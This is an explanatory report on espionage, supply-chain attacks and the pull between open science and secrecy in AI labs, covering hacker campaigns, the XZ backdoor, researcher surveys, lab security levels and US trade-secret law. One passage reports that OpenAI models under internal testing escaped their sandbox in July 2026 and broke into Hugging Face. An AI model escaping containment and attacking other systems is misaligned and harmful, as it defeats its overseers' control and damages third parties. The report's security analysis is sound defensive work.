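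Xu generally chose people with connections to China. James Gaylord, a retired FBI agent, told The New York Times that Chinese recruiters tell Chinese Americans there is no conflict between being American and sharing information with China. The recruiters add that their listeners must want China to prosper, so the pitch relies on national pride, even though it resembles an appeal to openness. Gaylord was describing a general pattern, and Xu does not make this argument in any of his known messages to Hua. According to the article, such recruitment exposes employees of Chinese origin to unfair suspicion. So many of them receive genuine invitations that neither their ancestry nor a lecture in China is much evidence of disloyalty.

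Scientific exchange helped Xu mainly by making his requests look normal at first. It gave him a reason to contact a stranger, pay for a trip and gather specialists to ask questions. Gaylord had interviewed visitors whose companies had approved every slide, but students crowded round them afterwards and kept pressing until the visitors began "answering around the edges". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Xu and his colleagues also hacked or copied computers in hotel rooms while the ministry took their owners to dinner. This approach could work on a visitor who had no views about open science, as long as they thought of an invited lecture as an ordinary part of a career, as most AI researchers would.

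## North Korean hackers who posed as fellow researchers

Hackers backed by North Korea posed as independent security researchers, got to know real ones and sent them files that infected their computers. Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer, had used a lecture invitation to meet an American engineer, but he still had to persuade the engineer to hand over GE's files. The hackers didn't need their victims to agree to disclose anything, so it made no difference whether the victims thought secrets should be public. Hackers aligned with China have since offered false collaborations to experts on AI policy. But a search of news reports and official warnings on 6 December 2026 found no state approach to an AI researcher in which a belief in openness was the documented motive.

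### A research blog with real guest authors

Security researchers look for flaws in software, and many publish what they find. On 25 January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, disclosed that someone had spent several months befriending security researchers under false names. In *New campaign targeting security researchers*, Weidemann (2021) attributed the campaign to a government-backed entity in North Korea, but Google did not publish its evidence.

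The hackers had set up a research blog with analyses of flaws that were already public, including "guest" posts by genuine researchers who did not know who ran it. They also created at least ten Twitter accounts and five LinkedIn profiles, which they used to link to the blog, post videos of their supposed discoveries and repost each other.

At least one of those discoveries was fake. On 14 January 2021, the hackers shared a video that supposedly showed a working attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Several people commented on YouTube that it was staged, and the hackers used a second account to insist that it was not. Spotting the fake did not reveal who had made it. Many people exaggerate their results, so a faked video is weak evidence of a foreign government's involvement.

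After contacting a researcher, the hackers asked to collaborate, then sent a project for Visual Studio, a Microsoft program for writing software. The project contained code for exploiting a flaw, as a collaborator would expect, and hidden malware that ran when the researcher built the project. Other victims' computers were infected after they only followed a link to the blog. Their versions of Windows and the Chrome browser were fully up to date, and Google could not yet explain how the infections happened.

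Weidemann does not say what the hackers wanted or took. They were probably after the researchers' unpublished work, because details of an unfixed flaw would help a state break into other computers.

### The return in 2023

The group continued after it was exposed. Later in 2021, Google found that the hackers had built a website for a fake security company, with new social-media profiles to match, according to The Record's *Google: North Korean hackers are still targeting security researchers*.

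Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes another campaign, which the company thought was likely by the same people because the methods were similar. In one case, the hackers talked with a researcher for months about collaborating on shared interests, first on X (formerly Twitter) and then on an encrypted messaging app. They then sent a file that exploited a *zero-day*, a flaw with no fix yet. Zero-days are scarce and lose their value once somebody notices them, so the hackers must have thought these researchers were worth a lot of effort.

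The hackers had also published a free tool on GitHub in September 2022 and updated it several times. It helped researchers download debugging symbols, which are labels that make a finished program easier to analyse, but it could also fetch and run any code the hackers chose. Its source code was public, so people could inspect it, but that didn't mean anyone had done so carefully. Google warned that people who had run the tool would probably need to reinstall their operating system.

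### Publishing, collaborating and running other people's code

The campaigns worked because the hackers behaved much as real members of the community do. A security researcher can earn a reputation under a pseudonym by publishing good work, without a degree or a well-known employer, which fits Merton's norm of universalism. But a good technical article is weak evidence that its author is safe to work with, and the hackers could write one just by analysing flaws that other people had found. The guest authors made the blog more credible because readers could look them up and find that they were real.

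Informal collaboration also helped the hackers. Researchers often meet online and start working together without a contract or an introduction, so a message from a stranger with the same interests is welcome. They also have to run each other's code, which is often the quickest way to check whether it does what its author claims.

AI researchers and hobbyists have similar habits. For example, people ran Presser's LLaMA download script and the anonymously uploaded miqu model. No known evidence suggests that either contained malware, but most of those people could not have been sure of that at the time.

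The hackers' approach was not an appeal to openness, since even a researcher who guarded every secret and thought weights should stay private could have built the infected project. The remedies also differ. Weidemann advised researchers to use separate physical or virtual computers for browsing, for files from other people and for their own research. This would limit what malware could reach, but it would not stop someone who had decided to give the secrets away.

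### The volunteer who took over XZ Utils

In March 2024 a programmer discovered a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a computer, in XZ Utils. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. An account called Jia Tan had added the backdoor, which an attacker could potentially have used to take control of affected computers. According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan had contributed to the project since at least late 2021 and had gained its developers' trust.

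The project had depended for years on one maintainer, Lasse Collin. Between April and June 2022, while Jia Tan was sending in useful work, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that maintenance was slow and urged Collin to share the job. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was already effectively a co-maintainer. By the end of December Jia Tan could add changes directly, and in March 2023 they prepared an official release, according to a timeline by BTW Media.

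The North Koreans faked a research career, whereas most of Jia Tan's work was apparently real. Jia Tan made more than 400 changes to the program between becoming co-maintainer and the discovery of the backdoor. A background check might have caught the deception, but volunteer projects rarely run them, and Collin had good reason to want help. He gave Jia Tan authority over the code but no secrets, because the program was already public.

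No one has established that a state was involved in the XZ case. The security researcher known as The Grugq suspects Russia's foreign intelligence service, because of the operation's patience and the accounts that pressed Collin to hand over control. Two other analysts studied when Jia Tan submitted work and found signs of a falsified time zone and of breaks on eastern European holidays. That evidence is too weak to identify a country or an agency, and a careful operator could have faked the holiday breaks too. BTW Media treats even coordination among the accounts that pressed Collin as a supported inference rather than a finding, and says the contribution record does not establish Jia Tan's identity, employer or motive.

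A similar attack in 2026 was much faster. It targeted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, a free package that other programs use to send requests over the web. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. Someone posing as the founder of a well-known company invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a messaging service. Assured (2026) reports that the workspace had the company's branding and fake members, some of them posing as other open-source maintainers. During an online meeting, Saayman saw an error message and installed what appeared to be an update, which gave the hackers access to his computer.

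About two weeks later, on 31 March, they published two infected versions of Axios, which stayed online for roughly three hours. SecurityWeek says over three million users likely installed them. The fake maintainers probably made the workspace look like somewhere Saayman belonged, but the deception depended on a business contact and a routine software update, not on any principle about sharing.

### False invitations to AI experts

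The closest parallel in AI is a campaign by hackers whom the security company Proofpoint calls TA419. According to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), in July 2026 they impersonated prominent economists and AI policy figures, including Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science office. They emailed people asking them to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed.

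The first message was harmless, but anyone who replied got a link that eventually led to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the hackers could use this page to get into an account even if it required a second login code. That February, they had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

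Greig's *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (2026) reports that the July emails went to AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that there were fewer than ten targets. One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, thought the email "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field and found that the sender was an impostor.

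Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The evidence is reasonable but circumstantial, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. The company also concluded that the hackers wanted to learn about American policymaking, not just steal technology. The emails are a documented case of a likely state operation disguised as collaboration on AI, but they targeted policy experts rather than people who build models. They invited recipients to give their opinions, which many such experts do for a living, and the hackers then tried to steal the contents of their accounts.

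An earlier campaign did reach people closer to the technology. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that in May 2024 hackers sent an AI-themed email to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* identified the malware as SugarGh0st RAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. In related campaigns, Cisco Talos, a security research group, found decoy documents that included a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper.

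The evidence of a state role is weaker here than for TA419. Language traces in the malware suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but they could have worked for a government, a company or themselves. Proofpoint could not tie the campaign with high confidence to a particular state objective.

### Other approaches to AI companies

Spies and thieves have also tried to reach AI companies without any scientific disguise. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 2 December, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. It covers these cases:

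- An engineer in Google's AI division said that a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch. He reported her, and was later told that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, but no public evidence identifies a government behind her.
- On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. The verdict is much stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, but the case is not known to have involved an appeal to openness.
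- Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi former engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and they say that what he meant to do with the recordings is still under investigation.

Anthropic has told investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities, and that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure its staff after they join. Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that the company has hired former intelligence personnel to watch for internal risks. A spy who applies under a false identity can gain access without persuading any existing employee, so this method also doesn't depend on what researchers believe.

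Official warnings come closer to describing an appeal to openness, but they are less specific. In August 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned universities that China and others exploit research in fields including AI. NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) gives the example of an American professor who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and monitor Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Scientific sharing led to harm in this case, but the research was in genetics, and the warning does not establish that the ministry recruited the professor or that the data was secret.

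China's Ministry of State Security, which employed Xu, gives its own citizens similar warnings. In March 2025 it said that foreign spies use academic exchanges, surveys and hobby groups as cover, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes a later post in which the ministry claimed that foreign agencies recruit people through such exchanges. Both governments have political reasons to make foreign contacts look dangerous, so their warnings are better evidence of what counterintelligence officers worry about than of how often it happens.

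### How much the lack of a known case means

The search on 6 December 2026 did not cover court dockets, which may record approaches that no journalist has reported. Companies also have little reason to publicise recruitment attempts, and successful spies keep theirs secret. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The absence of public reports is somewhat better evidence about clumsy attempts than about subtle ones. Engler and the Google engineer both became suspicious and told somebody, and their stories reached the press within months. If strangers were regularly asking AI researchers to hand over unreleased weights for the good of science, some of those researchers would probably have reported it, but elicitation at a conference would probably produce few reports.

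## What AI researchers believe should be public and what laboratories allow

Many AI researchers believe that AI models should be public, and in the largest survey of them, most wanted advanced models to be open-source. The companies that train the strongest models allow much less openness, and in October 2026 OpenAI and three safety researchers it had fired disagreed in public about whether the three had mishandled sensitive information. Because so many researchers favour openness, a laboratory can infer almost nothing from this belief about which of its staff might disclose secrets. It is more useful to limit what each person knows or to respond to what people do, but the strictest measures make research harder.

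### What the surveys asked

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which University College London researchers ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and a majority thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

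The survey did not define "open-source" because people in AI dispute what it means. Some respondents may have been thinking only of public weights, and others of code and training data as well. Fewer than 8% of the people invited started the survey, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The result is good evidence that the belief is widespread in the field, but weaker evidence of what staff believe at the few companies whose secrets a state would most want.

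*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an older survey of 524 researchers who had had papers accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, each was asked about publicly sharing three of seven aspects of research. Among those asked, 84% said that a high-level description of the methods "must be shared every time", the highest of six possible answers. Only 22% said this of the trained model, which includes the weights. Respondents generally thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data. Academics and people in industry did not differ significantly.

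This order of priorities is awkward for laboratories because researchers feel most strongly about sharing methods, which are harder to guard than weights. But the respondents were probably thinking of work meant for publication. The rule that a paper should describe its methods doesn't cover a method that a company never intended to publish.

The 22% from 2019 and the majority from 2024 come from different questions, so they don't show that support for open models has soared. A person can agree that advanced models should be open-source without thinking that researchers must share every model every time. Results also depend heavily on which answers a survey offers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) concerns whether conferences should publish the reviews of submitted papers. Depending on the policy, between 85% and 90% of respondents wanted reviewing to be at least partly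 open, but only 25% to 40% wanted it fully open. In a 2013 survey that compared only fully open and fully closed reviewing, 80% preferred fully open. If the London survey had offered gated access as an answer, many of its respondents might have chosen it.

Surveys of programmers are weak evidence of what AI researchers believe should be public. Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* (2025) reports that 82% of users polled had some or a great deal of experience with open-source technology, but people can use open-source tools without believing that their employer should give away its own models.

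Many researchers who favour openness also accept limits on it. In the 2019 survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing before they release work that might do harm. In 2024, more than 65% wanted some constraint on the use of public text and images to train models, such as asking creators' permission or letting them opt out. Most respondents also wanted open-source models, so some of them must hold both views.

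Neither survey asked whether people would break a confidentiality agreement. The closest question, from 2019, asked what respondents would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The listed answers did not include revealing secrets, and people do not always do what they say they would in a survey.

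Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers had little trust in governments and militaries, including those of the countries where they worked. They most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies. Many people who want models to be public would therefore dislike helping any army. That makes them poor targets for a recruiter who admits to working for a state, but their distrust would not protect them from someone like Xu, who claimed to represent a science association.

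### Published papers and withheld work

AI researchers have become much more open in what they publish. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists for documenting experiments, so Coakley and colleagues attribute it to a broader movement towards open science.

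One practical reason to share code is that it helps others reproduce the results. In one study, researchers reproduced the results of six out of seven papers that came with both code and data, but only five out of fifteen that came with data alone. The numbers are small, but the difference is unsurprising, because a written description usually leaves something out.

People share code for personal and commercial reasons too. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), academics treat code mainly as a way to get papers published, while researchers in industry see it as a way to gain credibility for themselves and money for their employers. A company researcher who shares a lot of code may therefore be doing it to build a career, without having any particular view about who should own knowledge.

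These figures cover only papers that researchers wrote and were free to publish. The leading companies have meanwhile disclosed less about their most important models. In 2019, OpenAI said that its text generator GPT-2 could be misused and at first released only a smaller version. It published the full model eight months later. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method.

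Companies rarely publish the rules their staff must follow, so it's hard for outsiders to tell how much those rules have tightened. The number of papers a company publishes is a poor guide. According to the blog post *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), Google DeepMind published more than 175 papers at a single conference in 2025, but it could have done so while holding back the few methods that matter most to its products.

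AI researchers learn as students to attach code to every paper, and some may find it hard to accept that their best work at a company may never become a paper. Some also think that secrecy about methods makes AI less safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that managing the risks of open-weight models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. O'Donovan and colleagues expect companies' growing dominance of the field to encourage secrecy.

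### The July 2026 letter on open weights

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026) describes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* how this renewed the argument over open-weight models. Open-weight models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed models, so safety advocates feared that anyone would soon be able to download a model capable of a similar attack. Many AI companies feared that the US government would respond by restricting open models.

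On 24 July a group of companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signers, including Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face. Meta and Mistral also signed, even though models from both had leaked. By August the letter had more than 250 signers, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signers argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argue that openness helps safety, because outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, and defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They add that closed models can be breached too, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each failure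 does more damage. The signers acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think a ban would be the wrong response.

They could cite the break-in itself, which Hugging Face said it could detect only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. The leading closed models generally refuse requests about cybersecurity because their developers don't want to assist attackers.

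Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a separate statement that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. But he was terrified that powerful models would soon help people carry out cyber and biological attacks, in which he thinks the attacker has a built-in advantage. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. The safety advocates worried more specifically about open models, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and nobody can recall all the copies.

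Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, thinks the ability to cut off access is less useful than it sounds. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), he argues that a company can only cut off its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. Many of the best open-weight developers are also beyond the US government's reach, and two million open models are already online. This is a good argument against restricting a model that is no better than those already available, but a much weaker one when a model can do something dangerous that no open model can do yet, because anyone who wanted that ability would have to get it from the company that owns the model. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how far ahead the closed models are, and for how long.

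The Centre for Future Generations recommends tiers of access based on how safe a model has proved to be and on the risks in each context. Developers could share more capable models under the right conditions and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse.

None of this supports disclosure without the owner's permission. The letter is about what governments should allow companies to release, and its signers say that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. OpenAI and Google could sign it while keeping their own best models closed. Because the signers are organisations, the letter can't show how many of their employees agree with it. But it shows that a belief in open weights is now respectable in the industry, and that an employee can hold it without being at odds with their employer.

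### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, and he said the company gave him no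 further details.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and did not link the firings to their communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The two sides therefore disagree about whether contact with METR was a reason for the firings.

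Wang, one of the other two researchers, said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed it, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni, the other researcher, had been working with people at other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. The researchers said that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

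They set out their case on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site that had reported on the concerns in September. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled. Permission to talk to an auditor doesn't settle what an employee may say. An investigator needs to see sensitive material, but the company can have good reasons to withhold unrelated secrets, so an employee may have to judge what to share in each message. If the letter describes Balesni's editing correctly, he was trying to make that judgement, but OpenAI might not have agreed with his choices.

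Neither side's account describes espionage. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of working for a foreign state or a rival, or of taking money. METR was there at the company's invitation. If a laboratory and experienced members of its safety staff can disagree this badly about what may be shared, a junior engineer asked a friendly question at a conference may have little idea where the limit is.

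The three researchers wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, some staff will become more careful with everybody, including auditors who depend on frank answers. Others may decide that even asking permission is risky and stop asking. A company that wants employees to report strange approaches needs them to believe they won't lose their jobs for describing a conversation.

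### Leaking or leaving

Tighter rules could make leaks more likely. A researcher who believes a result belongs to the public, but has no approved way to publish it, has to choose between that belief and loyalty to the employer. A company that forbids publication also denies researchers credit for their work. It can offer them money instead, but not everyone will consider that a fair exchange, and resentment over lost recognition can make the principle of openness more attractive.

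A leak is a poor way to get the credit back, though, because a leaker who wants to keep a career has to stay anonymous. A leaker also risks prosecution, and releases only one model or method. Leaving works much better, because an employee who moves to an organisation that publishes can put their name on years of open work. There are many places to go, since Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and several of the leading Chinese developers all support open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that GitHub held over five million AI-related projects by late 2025, compared with one million in 2020. Most of these are probably small and would not employ anyone, but people who believe in openness can contribute to them.

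Moving to a more open employer has drawbacks. Closed laboratories pay well, and few organisations of any kind have enough computing power to train the largest models. The new employer can also change its mind about openness, as Meta did for a time in 2026. The old employer remains at risk after a researcher leaves, because the researcher still remembers its methods.

There is little direct evidence about whether researchers who believe in openness are more likely to resign or to leak when a laboratory restricts publication. Resigning is lawful and far less dangerous, so it is probably more common, and it is what Stallman did. But a laboratory can't count on everyone who objects to resign, and a very small number of leakers is enough to do the damage.

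### Why the belief is a poor warning sign

Watching everyone who favours openness would fail as a security measure because it would cast suspicion on too many innocent people. Suppose that 2,000 of a laboratory's 4,000 employees think weights should be public, and that two of those supporters would leak them. A security team that suspected all the supporters would include both leakers, but it would also wrongly suspect 1,998 other people.

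The opinion carries so little information because so many people share it. Among all 4,000 employees, one in 2,000 would leak. Among the supporters, it is one in 1,000, so learning that somebody favours public weights only doubles a very small probability. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(leaker | supporter) = P(supporter | leaker) × P(leaker) ÷ P(supporter)

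The first term on the right can't be more than 1, so if half the staff are supporters, the probability can at most double. It doubles here only because the example assumes that both leakers are supporters. Someone who stole the weights for money and had no opinion about openness would go unnoticed.

Conduct can be much more informative. Suppose that 20 employees copy weight files over a year for no obvious work reason, and that one of the two leakers is among them. The team would have to question 19 innocent people to find one leaker, so each person on its list would be 100 times as likely to leak as the average employee. It would still miss the other leaker, as well as anyone who gave away a method in conversation without copying files.

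Suspecting people for their opinions would also do harm. Supporters would keep quiet, which would make the list even less useful, and some would leave. Others might stay and resent the suspicion. Resentment can help turn a harmless belief into a motive, so a laboratory could create the problem it was trying to detect.

### Security levels and their price

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for protecting methods. Each level is designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last and includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures that affect researchers directly.

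| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days | Basic computer security | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and a few weeks | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, labelled documents, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
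| 4 | A standard operation by a leading intelligence service, with up to $10 million | Review of publications and social media, travel rules, reporting of relationships | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work on secret methods, possibly living quarters on site | Severe |

The levels are benchmarks for comparison, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which one a laboratory should choose or which methods it should keep secret. The experts they consulted largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones, mainly over whether the protection was worth the disruption. People from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for expensive physical measures such as soundproofing, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential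 for defending against states.

*Compartmentalisation* means dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. It is an informal habit at level 2 and a formal system at level 3, with a list of authorised people for each compartment. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments. Compartmentalisation reduces the harm from a spy, a leaker or a careless talker because each can disclose only what they know. If a company is 98% sure that each person won't leak, cutting the number with access from 50 to ten raises the chance that nobody leaks from about 36% to about 82%.

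Compartments can hinder AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on training data may not hear that a colleague in another compartment has already solved the same problem. At level 5, nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly hard to reconcile with AI research. Compartments can also strengthen the feeling that a company is hiding knowledge from its own scientists, which is a problem when those scientists believe in sharing.

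Publication review appears only at level 4, although a laboratory could adopt it earlier. Reviewers can catch a slide or paragraph that reveals more than its author realised, and the process gives researchers an honest way to ask for permission. The majority that supported pre-publication review in 2019 were asked about discussing whether a publication might harm the public, but a company may also use review to protect its commercial lead. Researchers are more likely to accept commercial review if it is quick and if reviewers explain their refusals, because a delay can let a rival publish the same idea first and a refusal without reasons looks arbitrary.

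Briefings on elicitation are cheap and belong with the security training at level 2. They could be most useful by telling researchers which details the company wants to protect and which it is happy for them to discuss. They can also describe how a request stops being ordinary, as Xu's did when he asked for a list of the engineer's files. This sign doesn't depend on the visitor's nationality or the listener's opinions. There is little evidence on how well such training works. Some people notice an approach and tell somebody, as Engler and the Google engineer did, but a skilled listener may need only one unguarded sentence, and a researcher who treats every stranger as a spy will learn less at conferences.

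Monitoring at level 3 looks for unusual behaviour on the company's computers, such as somebody opening files they have never needed before. It can find a thief whatever the motive, and is designed to detect thefts as large as Linwei Ding's from Google. It will also flag people who are curious or have just changed projects, and staff may feel that the company doesn't trust them. Level 4 adds "canary traps", in which a company plants false information to identify the source of a leak. These carry an extra risk in a laboratory, because a colleague might mistake the false information for a real result and build on it.

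Protected reporting channels, finally, give an employee who believes the company is doing something dangerous an alternative to the press. They help most when the employee has a specific complaint. Someone who simply thinks model weights belong to everybody has no wrongdoing to report, and could use an internal channel only to repeat a disagreement that management has already heard. The channels also depend on employees trusting that reporting is safe, whatever protection the law provides. OpenAI's former researchers addressed their letter to the company's own safety committees, but only after they had lost their jobs.

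## Where sharing ends and espionage begins

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagreed about what an employee may tell an outsider. The law can't settle every such disagreement, but it distinguishes sharing from theft, and theft from espionage. A disclosure is wrongful if the owner did not permit it, and whether it is also espionage depends mainly on what the person responsible knew and intended regarding a foreign state. Someone who leaks a secret on principle, without wanting anybody to make money from it, may not have committed any of the main American offences, though their employer could still sue.

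### One method, disclosed five ways

Suppose that Anna, a researcher at an American AI company, has helped to find a way of selecting training data that cuts the cost of training a model by a third. The company keeps the method secret, and Anna thinks it should be public. She might disclose it in any of these ways:

- The company approves a paper about the method, and she publishes it.
- She posts a full description on a public forum, anonymously and without permission.
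- At a conference, she explains it to a stranger who has asked an intelligent question.
- She sends it to an "open research foundation" that promises to share it with the world. A foreign intelligence service secretly runs the foundation, and Anna doesn't know.
- She sends it to the same foundation, knowing who runs it.

| Disclosure | Permission | Recipient | What she hides from the company | What she gets back | Who she expects to benefit |
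|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved paper | Yes | Everyone | Nothing | Public credit | Everyone |
| Anonymous post | No | Everyone | Her identity | Nothing | Everyone |
| Conference conversation | No | The stranger | Usually nothing | Perhaps some technical talk | Nobody in particular |
| Foundation, Anna deceived | No | One state | The transfer | Thanks, perhaps a grant | The public |
| Foundation, Anna aware | No | One state | The transfer and the recipient | Thanks, perhaps a grant | The state |

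In every case the method is the same and a foreign government could obtain it, because its scientists read papers and forums too. So a disclosure isn't espionage merely because it benefits a foreign state. Publishing the paper is innocent because the company owns the method and agreed to give it away. Helping to invent the method does not normally entitle Anna to make that decision alone.

Concealment is harder to interpret. When Anna posts the method, she hides her name because she fears punishment, and honest whistleblowers often do so for the same reason. Hiding the disclosure itself would be stronger evidence of espionage, as the judges in Xu Yanjun's appeal recognised when they considered his efforts to keep GE from noticing his exchange with its engineer.

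Reciprocity is a weaker sign. Scientists who exchange results normally expect to learn something in return, so a foundation that asks for a great deal and offers only gratitude should arouse suspicion. But a state can easily make the exchange look fair by sending back harmless or already public material. Even if the exchange were fair, Anna would still need the company's permission, because the material she would be trading belongs to the company.

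Anna's guilt depends heavily on what she knows about the foundation, but the harm is the same because the state gets the method either way.

### When a method is a trade secret

Both main American offences apply only to trade secrets. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) defines a trade secret as information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't know it. Techniques and procedures count even if nobody has written them down, so a method that exists partly in Anna's memory can qualify.

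Measures to protect a secret don't have to be extreme to count as reasonable. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines, an appeals court thought a jury could find that a fence, a security checkpoint and confidentiality agreements with visitors and suppliers were enough. The company did not have to hide the machines from employees who needed them for their work. Courts also consider whether a company told its staff that the information was secret, so an AI company that never tells researchers which details it wants to protect may weaken its case.

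In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a trade secret from information the public does not generally know to information not generally known among people who could profit from it. If every leading laboratory already uses Anna's method, it is probably not a trade secret, even if no outsider has heard of it. This could be important in AI, where employees move between companies and several groups may discover the same technique independently.

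### Two offences with different tests of intent

Sections 1831 (*Economic espionage*) and 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibit almost the same acts. Both cover copying, downloading, sending or communicating a trade secret without authorisation, obtaining one by deception, and knowingly receiving a stolen one. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies. They differ mainly in the state of mind prosecutors must prove.

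Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, applies if the person intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a *foreign instrumentality* (roughly, a body that such a government substantially controls or sponsors) or a foreign agent. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Section 1832, which covers theft of trade secrets, can apply even when no foreign government is involved. The person must intend to turn the secret to "the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner", and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is 10 years.

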